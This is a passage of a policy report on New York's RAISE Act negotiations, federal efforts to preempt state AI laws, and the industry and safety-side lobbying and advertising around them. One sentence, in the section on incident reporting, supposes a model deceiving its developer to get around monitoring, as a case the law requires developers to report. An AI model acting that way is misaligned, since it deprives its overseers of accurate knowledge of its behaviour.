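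This procedure favors whoever can keep up pressure for six months. The bill's supporters had already won their vote and could only defend it. Opponents now had to persuade just the governor, in private talks, instead of a majority in both chambers. It is hard to keep volunteers and newspapers interested in a bill that has already passed, but a trade association has salaried staff, and an investor can save an advertising budget for the final weeks.

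The delay also gave Hochul a law she could copy. No state had a law of this kind in June, but by December another Democratic governor had signed one that the industry had already helped to soften.

### Fundraisers, advertisements and text messages

People on both sides of the RAISE Act debate helped Hochul raise money for her November 2026 re-election campaign. On 3 October Bores co-hosted a fundraiser for her at a Manhattan restaurant. AI experts and software engineers attended, and it brought in nearly $250,000. San Francisco Public Press, drawing on *The New York Times*, reports that she also travelled to San Francisco to raise money with the help of Ron Conway and Julie Samuels. Conway, the investor who reportedly lobbied against SB 1047, had opposed the RAISE Act for months and backed Leading the Future. Samuels runs Tech:NYC, a trade group that wanted the Act to look more like California's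 law. The press accounts give no total for the money Conway and Samuels helped raise.

Dayen reports in *The American Prospect* that unnamed sources suggested Hochul delayed acting on the bill to collect as much as possible from both camps. The timing is consistent with this, but it is weak evidence because New York governors often leave contested bills until December. Hochul's spokesperson told Dayen that she "remains committed to advancing AI responsibly".

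In the weeks before Governor Kathy Hochul's decision on the RAISE Act, the American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $100,000 on digital advertisements. It also sent New Yorkers text messages warning that the Act would destroy jobs and stifle innovation. The AI Alliance spent between $17,000 and $25,000 on its own advertisements in about a month, and they may have reached more than two million people, according to figures from Meta's public ad library reported in *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025).

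These sums are small, with the two advertising campaigns together costing perhaps half of what the supporters' fundraiser collected in one evening. But the sums don't include the industry's lobbying or reflect the threat from Leading the Future, which had more than $100 million behind it and had already made Bores its first target in his run for Congress. Gounardes said that he and Bores "felt a lot of pressure from the VC [venture capital] community" while they negotiated with Hochul.

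Supporters campaigned too. Of 79 letters to legislators about the bill, 73 backed it. On 12 December more than 150 parents urged Hochul to sign, in a letter organised by The Tech Oversight Project (2025) and another advocacy group.

### Ten days in December

On 9 December Hochul sent the sponsors her proposed changes. She had replaced the whole bill with text taken almost word for word from SB 53, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). At first she treated this as her best offer, but the sponsors refused it. MultiState reports that the alternative was a veto.

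They settled in time for Hochul to sign on 19 December, eight days after President Trump ordered federal officials to challenge state AI laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her signing memo, in which she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". On 8 January 2026, as the Senate printed the chapter amendment, Newsom boasted in a speech that New York had "adopted our approach".

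The table compares the Act as legislators passed it, from AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, with the amendment, from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The amended fines come from BillTrack50's summary of that bill.

| | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Developers of a model above 10^26 operations; the main duties apply only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Same as the amended Act |
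| Releasing unsafe models | Banned if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban | No ban |
| What counts as an incident | Critical harm, or events such as theft of weights or failed safeguards that clearly show a higher risk of it | Catastrophic harm; theft of weights or loss of control that causes death or injury; some deception by a model | Same as the amended Act |
| Deadline for reports | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
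| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation |
| Start date | 90 days after signature, or 19 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2026 |

The RAISE Act's ban on risky releases was probably the largest loss. It was the only rule in the Act that could have stopped a company from releasing a model, and the attorney general could have asked a court to enforce it. The amended Act requires large developers to describe how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and to follow that description, but it does not forbid a risky release that a developer's own framework allows.

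The new revenue test matters less for now because both versions cover the leading developers. But a company with billions from investors and little revenue would escape the main duties, though it would still have to report incidents. According to City & State, the sponsors' test would also have covered more Chinese developers, whose revenue tends to be lower. The amended Act no longer covers distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones. The passed version covered them if the computing cost more than $5 million.

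The legislature passed the amendment on 11 March 2026 and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*. The signing came eight days after the Act's original start date, so unless the amendment applied retroactively, the stronger version was briefly in force, at least on paper.

### What companies must report in New York

Reporters and lawyers have read the amended incident rule differently. San Francisco Public Press argues that it turned an early warning system into paperwork after a disaster, while City & State counted it among the sponsors' wins. *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, a law firm's note to clients by Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues, called New York's reporting duties "significantly stricter" than California's. But they wrote the note before the amendment's text was public, and its description of an incident followed the version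 that legislators had passed.

The two readings are partly about different provisions. New York's deadline for reporting incidents is stricter than California's, and it runs from when a developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred, rather than from when the developer discovers it. But the two laws define an incident in exactly the same words.

Suppose hackers copy a model's weights and nobody is hurt. The RAISE Act as passed would have required the developer to tell the state within 72 hours if the theft clearly showed an increased risk of critical harm. Under the amended Act, the developer doesn't have to report the theft. If someone later dies as a result, it must report within 72 hours of having reason to believe the theft caused the death.

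San Francisco Public Press is right about theft and loss of control, the cases that worried the sponsors most. But it goes too far in suggesting that a company has no duties before a disaster unless it accurately predicts the disaster's scale. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, the developer must report it when the episode shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been harmed. It is unclear how often companies will decide that an episode meets this standard.

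### The case for matching California, and what the sponsors kept

Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the deal as a step towards less "patchwork policy" and clearer expectations for companies that operate in several states. Hochul likewise spoke of a "unified benchmark" (quoted in Schwartz, 2026, *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*). The argument has some force, because the same few companies fall under both laws, and with two definitions of an incident their lawyers would have to assess every event twice.

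Consistency between the two states' laws explains only some of the cuts. A company that obeys the law pays nothing extra if New York's fine is $10 million and California's is $1 million. A company could also meet both states' reporting rules by following the stricter one, so consistency does not require the weaker rule. Hochul's complaint about specificity is a better argument against the ban, because the Act as passed did not say how much risk was unreasonable.

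The sponsors called the result a victory. Gounardes told City & State that New York now had "the strongest law in the country", and Bores said they had proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling". Besides the 72-hour deadline, they won wording that requires developers to describe "in detail" how they *handle* risks, while California's law requires them to describe how they *approach* risks. They also kept a higher fine for repeat violations.

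Their most valuable gain may be a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, funded by fees on the large developers. MultiState notes that the department can write regulations and may consider further reporting requirements. New York can therefore tighten some rules without another vote, if a future governor wants to. California's legislators had removed a narrower power of this kind from SB 53, which would have let the attorney general redefine which developers the bill covered.

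Gounardes told San Francisco Public Press that Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach to defining an incident and that the sponsors had failed to change its mind, but he promised to try again. On 15 May 2026 he introduced a bill in the New York State Senate (2026) that would have the new office set minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks. Another Senate bill would restore outside checks on whether developers follow those frameworks.

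## Attempts to override state AI laws from Washington

The companies and trade groups that had softened SB 53 and the RAISE Act still faced new bills in California and New York, as well as bills in other states. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. The count includes all AI bills, not only those about frontier AI.

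Defeating most state bills is not enough for opponents of state AI laws, because every leading developer does business in California and New York, and a strict law in either state binds them all. Some governors also sign bills over opponents' objections. CCIA opposed Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI law, at a hearing in March 2026 and asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it in May, but he signed it. A federal law overriding the states would undo such defeats and block future state bills. Its backers would have to pass it only once, though that would be hard because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate.

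Developers' obligations under a federal override would depend on its form. Congress usually preempts state law while setting a national rule on the same subject, as it did for food labels in 1990. A moratorium without federal standards removes the states' rules without replacing them. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, a critical account of the 2025 campaign, calls this almost unprecedented. That is a little too strong, because the 1994 trucking law it cites as ordinary preemption mostly removed state control of prices and routes without a federal substitute. But no federal law in 2025 required AI developers to publish safety plans or report incidents, so a moratorium would have left them with no such duties anywhere in the country.

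| Proposal | State laws it would block | Federal duties for developers in return |
|---|---|---|
| House budget bill, May 2025 | Laws aimed specifically at AI, for ten years | None |
| Senate version, June 2025 | The same, in states that took new broadband money | None |
| Cruz–Blackburn text, June 2025 | The same for five years, with exemptions for child safety and personal likeness | None |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, for three years | Safety plans, incident reports, outside audits |
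| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks | The same, plus emergency orders to halt a model |
| Revision announced in November 2026 | Laws less protective than the federal one | Full text not yet released |

### The ten-year ban and the broadband money

The idea of a moratorium on state AI laws seems to have come from Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that receives some funding from Google and Amazon. In May 2024 he proposed a "learning period" during which states would hold off on regulating AI. That December, a bipartisan House task force suggested combining preemption of state laws with a strong federal standard. Its co-chair Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told a conference in February 2025 that "we can't preempt something with nothing".

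The companies submitted written requests when the Trump administration invited comments on its AI plan. OpenAI asked for preemption with a purely voluntary federal framework. Google asked for a "unified national framework", and a16z for a law overriding state restrictions on developing models. TechNet, whose members include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic, proposed a moratorium on state laws about frontier AI development until national standards existed. Amazon complained of a patchwork of state laws without explicitly requesting preemption, and neither Microsoft nor Anthropic mentioned preemption.

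In May 2025 the House went further than most of these requests and put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into the "One Big Beautiful Bill", President Trump's tax and spending package. The House passed the bill by a single vote. Obernolte supported the ban, even though it included no federal rules to replace the state laws.

A budget bill of this kind can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but under the Byrd Rule its contents must concern the budget. The Senate parliamentarian advises on what qualifies. The moratorium on state AI laws plainly had another purpose, so Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, tied it to money. States would have to accept the moratorium to get a share of $500 million in new broadband grants. To general surprise, the parliamentarian accepted this in June.

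She then reopened her ruling, and Cruz's side had to clarify the text. The grants belonged to an existing $42.5 billion broadband programme, and the earlier wording might have let the Commerce Department withhold a state's share of the $42.5 billion even if the state took none of the new $500 million. The revised text put that share at risk only if the state took some of the new money.

Because states could avoid the moratorium by declining federal broadband money, it was much less useful against the laws that frontier developers feared. Obsolete calculates that Montana's total broadband allocation equalled 22% of its state budget, compared with 0.3% for New York. Rural, mostly Republican states would have found the money hard to refuse, but they were also the least likely to regulate AI. New York could have declined the money and kept the RAISE Act.

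### Who lobbied for the moratorium

Two people who spoke to Obsolete anonymously, a political consultant and a technology lobbyist, named a16z as a driving force. The consultant also named Meta. They disagreed about how the campaign began. The lobbyist thought the provision came from a16z rather than the largest companies, while the consultant described a coordinated effort by companies already facing state bills. Both sources opposed the campaign, so their accounts warrant some caution.

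The largest companies preferred to work through others. According to Obsolete, the *Financial Times* reported that a lobbyist acting for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft was pushing for the moratorium. OpenAI's Chris Lehane endorsed preemption on LinkedIn, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a patchwork of state rules "would probably be a real mess". The Abundance Institute, a libertarian think tank that does not disclose its funders, responded to Republican governors' objections.

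American Edge, an advocacy group that has received tens of millions of dollars from Meta, told Punchbowl News that it was spending a seven-figure sum on cable and online advertisements for the moratorium. The companies' federal reports do not show how much they spent on direct lobbying over the moratorium.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the moratorium in *The New York Times*, calling it "far too blunt an instrument". He partly sympathized with the wish for simpler rules but objected to blocking state regulation without a federal plan. Anthropic was still a member of TechNet.

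### The opposing coalition and the 99 to 1 vote

Nearly all Senate Democrats opposed the moratorium, so four Republican defectors would be enough to remove it. Josh Hawley distrusted special treatment for large technology companies. Other Republicans, including Florida Governor Ron DeSantis, defended the states' right to legislate. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect both children online and Nashville's musicians, whose voices AI can imitate.

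Outside the Senate, the ban's opponents included a bipartisan group of 40 state attorneys general and, on the right, the House Freedom Caucus and the advocacy arm of the Heritage Foundation. Unions, consumer groups, civil rights organisations and faith groups also opposed it, as did the Future of Life Institute and other AI safety groups. The safety groups could hardly have assembled such a coalition on their own, and it formed largely because the ban was so broad. Public Citizen, a consumer group, estimated that the ban would override more than 200 state laws, and the attorneys general warned that laws on sexual deepfakes, automated phone scams and rent-setting software were at risk.

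In the last days before the vote, Cruz and Blackburn agreed on a weaker version. It cut the ban to five years and exempted laws on children's online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's name, voice or likeness. But it also barred state laws from placing an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, thought the text would probably fail to protect the laws it was meant to exempt. *Senators Reject 10-Year Ban on State-Level AI Regulation* (Perrigo and Chow, 2025) reports that about 140 mostly left-leaning groups warned that companies could use the vague wording to challenge "nearly any state law in court". Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, said he had called Blackburn to urge her to strike the ban altogether.

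Blackburn abandoned the deal and, with the Democrat Maria Cantwell, proposed an amendment to delete the moratorium. It passed by 99 votes to 1 after 4 a.m. on 1 July 2025. *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes a Politico account that a frustrated Cruz had himself urged colleagues to remove the provision. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it, and someone with knowledge of the matter told Perrigo and Chow that this may have been a mistake.

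The vote total overstates the Senate's opposition to preemption. Once Cruz lacked a majority, his allies gained nothing by voting for a provision that was going to fail. By autumn, several Republican leaders were looking for another bill to attach preemption to.

### The defence bill and the executive order

Supporters of preemption settled on the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual military policy bill. Congress almost always passes it, so members try to attach measures that would struggle alone. News outlets reported on 17 November 2025 that House Republican leaders were considering it for preemption, and Trump publicly backed the idea the next day, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025), a paper critical of preemption from the progressive Center for American Progress.

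The Byrd Rule did not apply to the defence bill, but the bill needed 60 votes in the Senate and therefore Democratic support. Republicans dropped the provision in December. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, called it "controversial" and said that "both sides are kind of dug in", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which takes money from safety-focused donors, was one of the main groups resisting the provision.

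Trump then acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving broadband money left over from building networks. FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025) reports that two White House advisers were also to draft recommendations for a uniform federal law.

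The order could not repeal or suspend any state law. A president can direct federal lawyers to challenge a state law, but to block it, a court must find that it violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law. Congress had passed no frontier-AI law for SB 53 to conflict with. That left constitutional arguments such as the one a16z had raised against SB 1047, that a state may not unduly burden commerce beyond its borders. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it rejected a similar challenge to California's pork rules in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*.

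The threat to broadband money was more immediate, but again it mattered most to states that depended on the grants. A state that lost money under the order could still enforce its law.

Orders of this kind may also deter legislators, but this is hard to measure because nobody counts the bills they decide not to introduce. Hochul still signed the RAISE Act, and Lamont still signed Connecticut's law. In 2026, Illinois legislators passed a frontier AI law that includes outside audits.

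On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a proposed framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the framework would bar states from regulating AI development, on the grounds that it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for national security. States would keep general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, and control over where companies build data centres. Democrats thought the plan neglected workers, privacy and transparency. They also had a reason to wait, according to an account posted by the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a member of the House Democratic leadership, because winning the House in November would strengthen their bargaining position.

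### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte spent months looking for a Democratic partner and found Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. She wrote that she came to support a bill because of the hacking abilities of Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026. On 4 June they published a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a proposal that would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the danger was imminent. They would also have to hire a federally licensed auditor to check their compliance and the adequacy of their safety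 measures twice a year. Penalties could reach $1 million a day, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under SB 53.

In exchange for preemption, the proposal offered safety advocates the audits they had lost in both California and New York. NetChoice supported the effort in general but objected to the "aggressive auditing regime". ARI ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state laws. Its president, Brad Carson, who also heads Public First Action, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would set a federal maximum for state laws instead of a minimum.

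Much of the dispute was over how many state laws the draft would override. Trahan's office said it would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and would also override a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarking. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI who favours safety rules, expected courts to find that the draft overrode considerably more. Bullock noted that no earlier statute used the phrase "specifically regulating". In comparable cases, judges have looked at what a state law does in practice, whatever its wording. The Supreme Court, for example, treated California's ban on selling meat from mistreated pigs as a command to slaughterhouses, which federal law did not let the state regulate.

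If a court reasoned the same way about AI, a state could not avoid preemption by regulating the companies that offer a chatbot instead of those that train the model. The draft counted fine-tuning as development, so a child-safety rule that a company could meet only by retraining its chatbot might be preempted, though Bullock considers this uncertain. He is more confident that a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material would be preempted.

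### The case for a national rule, and the reply

CCIA's best-known argument is its chief economist's November 2025 estimate that preemption would improve the federal government's finances by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends mainly on CCIA's assumption about how much state laws slow adoption. It is also a poor guide to the effects of frontier-AI laws, which fully cover only a few companies.

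Bullock makes a better case for federal rules, based on the limits of what states can do. Illinois requires audits, but the developer pays the auditor and the law gives no state agency explicit power to write detailed standards. He expects auditors to compete for business by being lenient. A federal agency could license auditors, police their conflicts of interest and set minimum standards for their work. It could also set minimum standards for safety frameworks. Elon Musk's company xAI complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a cursory framework, and the state has no realistic way to demand more.

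National security strengthens this argument. On 12 June 2026 the administration used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Whether or not the danger justified this, officials improvised with powers designed for other purposes, and Anthropic had no established way to contest the decision. Congress can solve that problem, but California cannot.

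There is also a democratic argument for federal preemption. If companies build one product for the whole country and follow the strictest state law, California legislators effectively set rules for people in Texas, who cannot vote them out.

In response to the patchwork argument, Obsolete asked supporters of the moratorium for examples of state AI laws where obeying one means breaking another. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute cited 57 different definitions of AI in state legislation, but no such conflict. Differing definitions do cost money, but that is a better reason to harmonise them than to forbid states to act.

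Critics also doubt that Congress would keep a national rule up to date. California passed a general privacy law in 2018, and Congress still has not passed one. Bullock's main objection to the draft was that it would block laws states might pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when models will be more capable and the dangers perhaps clearer. A three-year limit helps only if Congress does not extend it. The new federal rules would also depend on the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, had generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns.

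States have also supplied most of the ideas for regulating AI. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found that states had passed modest proposals that mirror industry practice, while the strictest proposals had failed. It suggested using these state experiments as a blueprint for a federal law. Obernolte and Trahan's draft did so, copying some transparency rules almost word for word from SB 53. A federal ceiling on state rules would end the experiments just as Congress began to learn from them.

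I find the case for federal rules much stronger than the case for stopping the states.

Licensed auditors and a lawful procedure for halting a model would work much the same if states could impose additional duties. Only uniformity requires a federal limit on what states can impose, and uniformity is least valuable where a few rich companies already face nearly identical laws. The remaining argument for a limit is political, because Republicans who want preemption may not vote for audits without it. Bullock would accept a trade in which federal rules on transparency, audits and incidents replace only the state rules on those subjects.

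### From a ceiling to a floor

The sponsors moved towards that trade on 23 July 2026, when they introduced the frontier part of their draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. They still promised a uniform standard to prevent a patchwork of state laws in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). But *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) preempts state law only on transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers handle those risks, and incident reporting. It expressly leaves states free to protect minors, apply general laws and govern their own use of AI.

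The bill would also let the government suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Suspension orders would lapse after 90 days unless renewed, and developers could challenge them in court. No federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on that ground by any other means, which would rule out a repeat of the improvised Fable 5 decision.

States could not "adopt or enforce" rules that impose "new substantive obligations" in the three subjects, but the meaning of "new" is unclear. If it means later than the federal act, existing laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act would stay in force. If it means additional to the federal duties, parts of both could be preempted.

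*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a September Reuters report that senators Thune, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were meanwhile negotiating their own bill, which would require developers to design against catastrophic risks and let the federal government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state laws, but the senators had not published its text.

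Democrats won the House in the November elections. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. By 29 November she had not released the full text. Her office had quoted nine organisations praising the July version, and CCIA was not among them. The revision offers CCIA's members less than the July version did, because New York could still restore everything Hochul removed from the RAISE Act.

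Congress had enacted none of these proposals by the start of December 2026. The FRONTIER Act will expire with the current Congress on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. If it expires, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. A Democratic House may prefer a federal minimum that states can exceed, but a bill needs President Trump's signature, and the White House asked Congress in its framework to override state laws that impose "undue burdens".

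## What the campaigns say, in arguments and in advertising

Opponents of state AI laws made much the same case in Sacramento, Albany and Washington, and Leading the Future repeated much of it in a December 2025 television advertisement. Slashdot's *Pro-AI Group Launches First of Many Attack Ads for US Election* quotes much of the script from *The Washington Post*. In the ad, the group accused Alex Bores of creating "a chaotic patchwork of state rules" that would "crush innovation" and cost New York jobs.

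### The arguments against the laws

The number of state bills, such as CCIA's count of 1,134 in 2025, is the usual evidence for the patchwork argument, but it is weak evidence because most of those bills failed and a law that copies a neighbouring state's definitions adds little compliance work. Better evidence would be a developer's accounts showing the cost of differences between laws separately from the cost of the rules themselves, or a product that a company kept out of a state because of its law.

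Bores responded in NBC News' *The candidate at the center of the brewing midterm AI war* that his opponents "don't want a national standard" and mention one only to justify overriding the states. Josh Vlasto, who leads Leading the Future with Zac Moffatt, denied to CNBC that the group opposes state laws, and cited its support for the final RAISE Act. His position is consistent, since a New York law that matches California's hardly creates a patchwork. The group's support for the final act also suggests that it objected to how strict Bores's version was, which is a different complaint from the one in the advertisement.

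Leading the Future's stated mission, as quoted by Michigan Public, includes opposing policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". A Senate Commerce Committee paper promoting the 2025 moratorium also warned that America could lose its lead to China unless Congress acted soon. Frontier-AI bills would have this effect only if their safety rules slowed American developers enough to matter compared with other factors, such as the supply of advanced chips. SB 53 has applied to the leading American developers since January 2026, so its critics could now check whether it has delayed any models. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told NOTUS in *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms* that some groups wanted to "open the door for China to dominate" AI, but he did not explain how a published safety plan would do that.

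Some candidates on the safety side make their own argument about China. The Texas Tribune reports that Colin Allred and Carlos De La Cruz, congressional candidates backed by Public First's super PACs, both favour export controls on advanced chips.

The argument that regulation burdens small companies more than large ones is weakest against the main laws in dispute, because SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act exempt small developers from their main duties. Opponents of SB 1047 also feared that it would harm start-ups indirectly by reducing their access to open models. A developer withdrawing an open model and blaming the law would be good evidence of such harm. The argument is stronger against laws on chatbots or hiring software, which can apply to small firms.

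Some opponents dismiss the risks as speculative. In January 2026 Vlasto accused Bores of appeasing "doomer supporters", a disparaging term for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. Two months earlier, in remarks published by Newsio (2025), Bores had said that he takes the companies' predictions seriously, and that the abilities that might cure diseases might also help someone build a biological weapon. That is a fair answer to anyone who promises investors such cures, but it shows only that the danger is possible. Estimating how likely it is requires testing what models can actually help people do. Dismissing the risks also became awkward for the Trump administration's allies in June 2026, when the administration itself restricted an Anthropic model on security grounds.

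The two camps mean different things when they talk about jobs. Leading the Future means jobs at AI companies, which might move or never be created. It gave no number in the published script, and nobody can yet measure the RAISE Act's effect on hiring because the law takes effect only in January 2027. Bores and his supporters mean jobs that AI may replace, and Public First named its Democratic super PAC Jobs and Democracy. The RAISE Act is poor evidence for their claim too, because it deals with biological weapons and stolen models and does nothing to stop an employer from automating an office.

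### The arguments against the advocates

The advertisement also said that "groups funded by convicted felon Sam Bankman-Fried" backed Bores. Bankman-Fried ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was a leading donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money can do the most good and has paid for much AI safety work. The charge has a factual basis. Wieder reports in *'I got crushed'* that Bankman-Fried's super PAC spent $100,000 supporting Bores's first run for the Assembly in 2022, three years before the advertisement. Candidates do not control what super PACs spend.

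The broader claim is that billionaires from the effective altruism movement pay for a single network of safety groups. Funding records support part of it. Public First Action had raised $80 million by June 2026. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) puts Anthropic's share at $40 million, twice its original gift. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave another $1 million. Most of the other donors are anonymous, so the records don't show whether effective altruists are among them.

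Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that two Democratic operatives formed in June 2026, does not fit the claim well. Wimbish, writing in *The American Prospect*, lists the American Federation of Teachers and the Working Families Party among its funders. Jenkins also lists a former general partner at Andreessen Horowitz. A grant to either side also does not show that the recipient's views can be bought.

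In the best-known charge, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was replying on X, on 14 October 2025, to Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who had described AI as a "real and mysterious creature".

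Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei published a statement describing the company's work with the government, and Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) reports that Anthropic again called for a national standard. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman also defended the company, as Nolan (2025) reports in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

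Regulatory capture would mean that Anthropic had obtained rules that hurt its rivals more than itself. There is a little evidence of this, since Anthropic already published a safety policy and so had less to change under SB 53 than a rival that took such policies less seriously. But the law imposes the same duties on Anthropic as on OpenAI or Google, and it spares the start-ups that Sacks said he was defending. The "frenzy" of state bills in 2025 covered a wide range of AI subjects, while Anthropic is known to have lobbied on only a few bills about frontier models.

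Whether Anthropic spreads fear depends on whether its staff believe what they say. Several left OpenAI over safety before they had their own product to protect, which is evidence that they are sincere, though they could still be wrong.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI used a lawsuit to look for hidden funders. Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a competitor, had challenged the company's restructuring in court, and in April 2025 OpenAI filed counterclaims accusing him of trying "to take down OpenAI" (OpenAI, 2025). A party to a lawsuit can subpoena relevant documents from outsiders, and in early August OpenAI served subpoenas on Encode, which was then sponsoring SB 53, and on its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, according to *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025). In an account reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI #15*, Calvin says a sheriff's deputy came to his home as he and his wife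 sat down to dinner.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that using a sheriff was standard procedure and that the company was checking whether its critics had coordinated with Musk and who paid for their campaigns. Part of the demand fits this explanation. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, and OpenAI asked for documents about any part Musk had played in founding the group. Calvin said that no such documents existed.

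But *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* reports that OpenAI also asked Encode for all its documents and communications about SB 53 or the bill's "potential impact on OpenAI". It is hard to see how those relate to Musk's lawsuit. Kwon replied that OpenAI never opposed SB 53 and only submitted comments on harmonising it with other standards, according to The Decoder.

Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, a nonprofit that had criticised OpenAI, received a nearly identical subpoena. It covered all his group's communications with journalists, lawmakers and former OpenAI employees. Johnston said he would have answered "man I wish" if the company had simply asked whether Musk funded him.

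According to Particle News, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits, six of which had no part in the lawsuit. Some of the nonprofits said insurers had turned them down. Some OpenAI employees publicly questioned the tactic. Encode, which had three staff, found lawyers who worked for free, and Calvin said this saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Whatever OpenAI intended, a small group without free lawyers would have had a strong reason to avoid speaking out again.

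### Build American AI and the purchased supporters

Leading the Future's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, began work in the autumn of 2025. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that the group planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising by the spring. Vlasto and Moffatt promised to challenge "misinformation being spread by ideological groups". In late November, as Republican leaders considered putting preemption into the defence bill, the group launched a $10 million campaign on television and online. According to a memo seen by CNBC (2025), the campaign would also include 10,000 calls to lawmakers' offices in one week.

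The group says it has more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* used Google and Meta data to estimate that by early March 2026 the group had spent $500,000 to $600,000 on advertisements asking people to sign up, or about a dollar per supporter. Most of the supporters are probably real people, but it is unclear what they support. The group said in one advertisement that "Congress must act now", which might appeal to someone who wants strict rules, but in its template letter to legislators it asked them to "clear away unnecessary regulations". Brad Carson of Public First Action called the list "vaporware".

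Paid influencers are harder to trace. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reported in November 2026 that companies or groups had probably paid more than 80 people on X to promote articles favourable to the AI industry, including attacks on "AI doomers". Most did not disclose any payment, but one post did and named Build American AI. The payments are mostly unproven, and the Midas Project, which publishes Model Republic, has its own dispute with the industry. It is uncertain who paid for the posts defending chip sales to China. If the AI industry's allies did, they undercut their own warnings about China.

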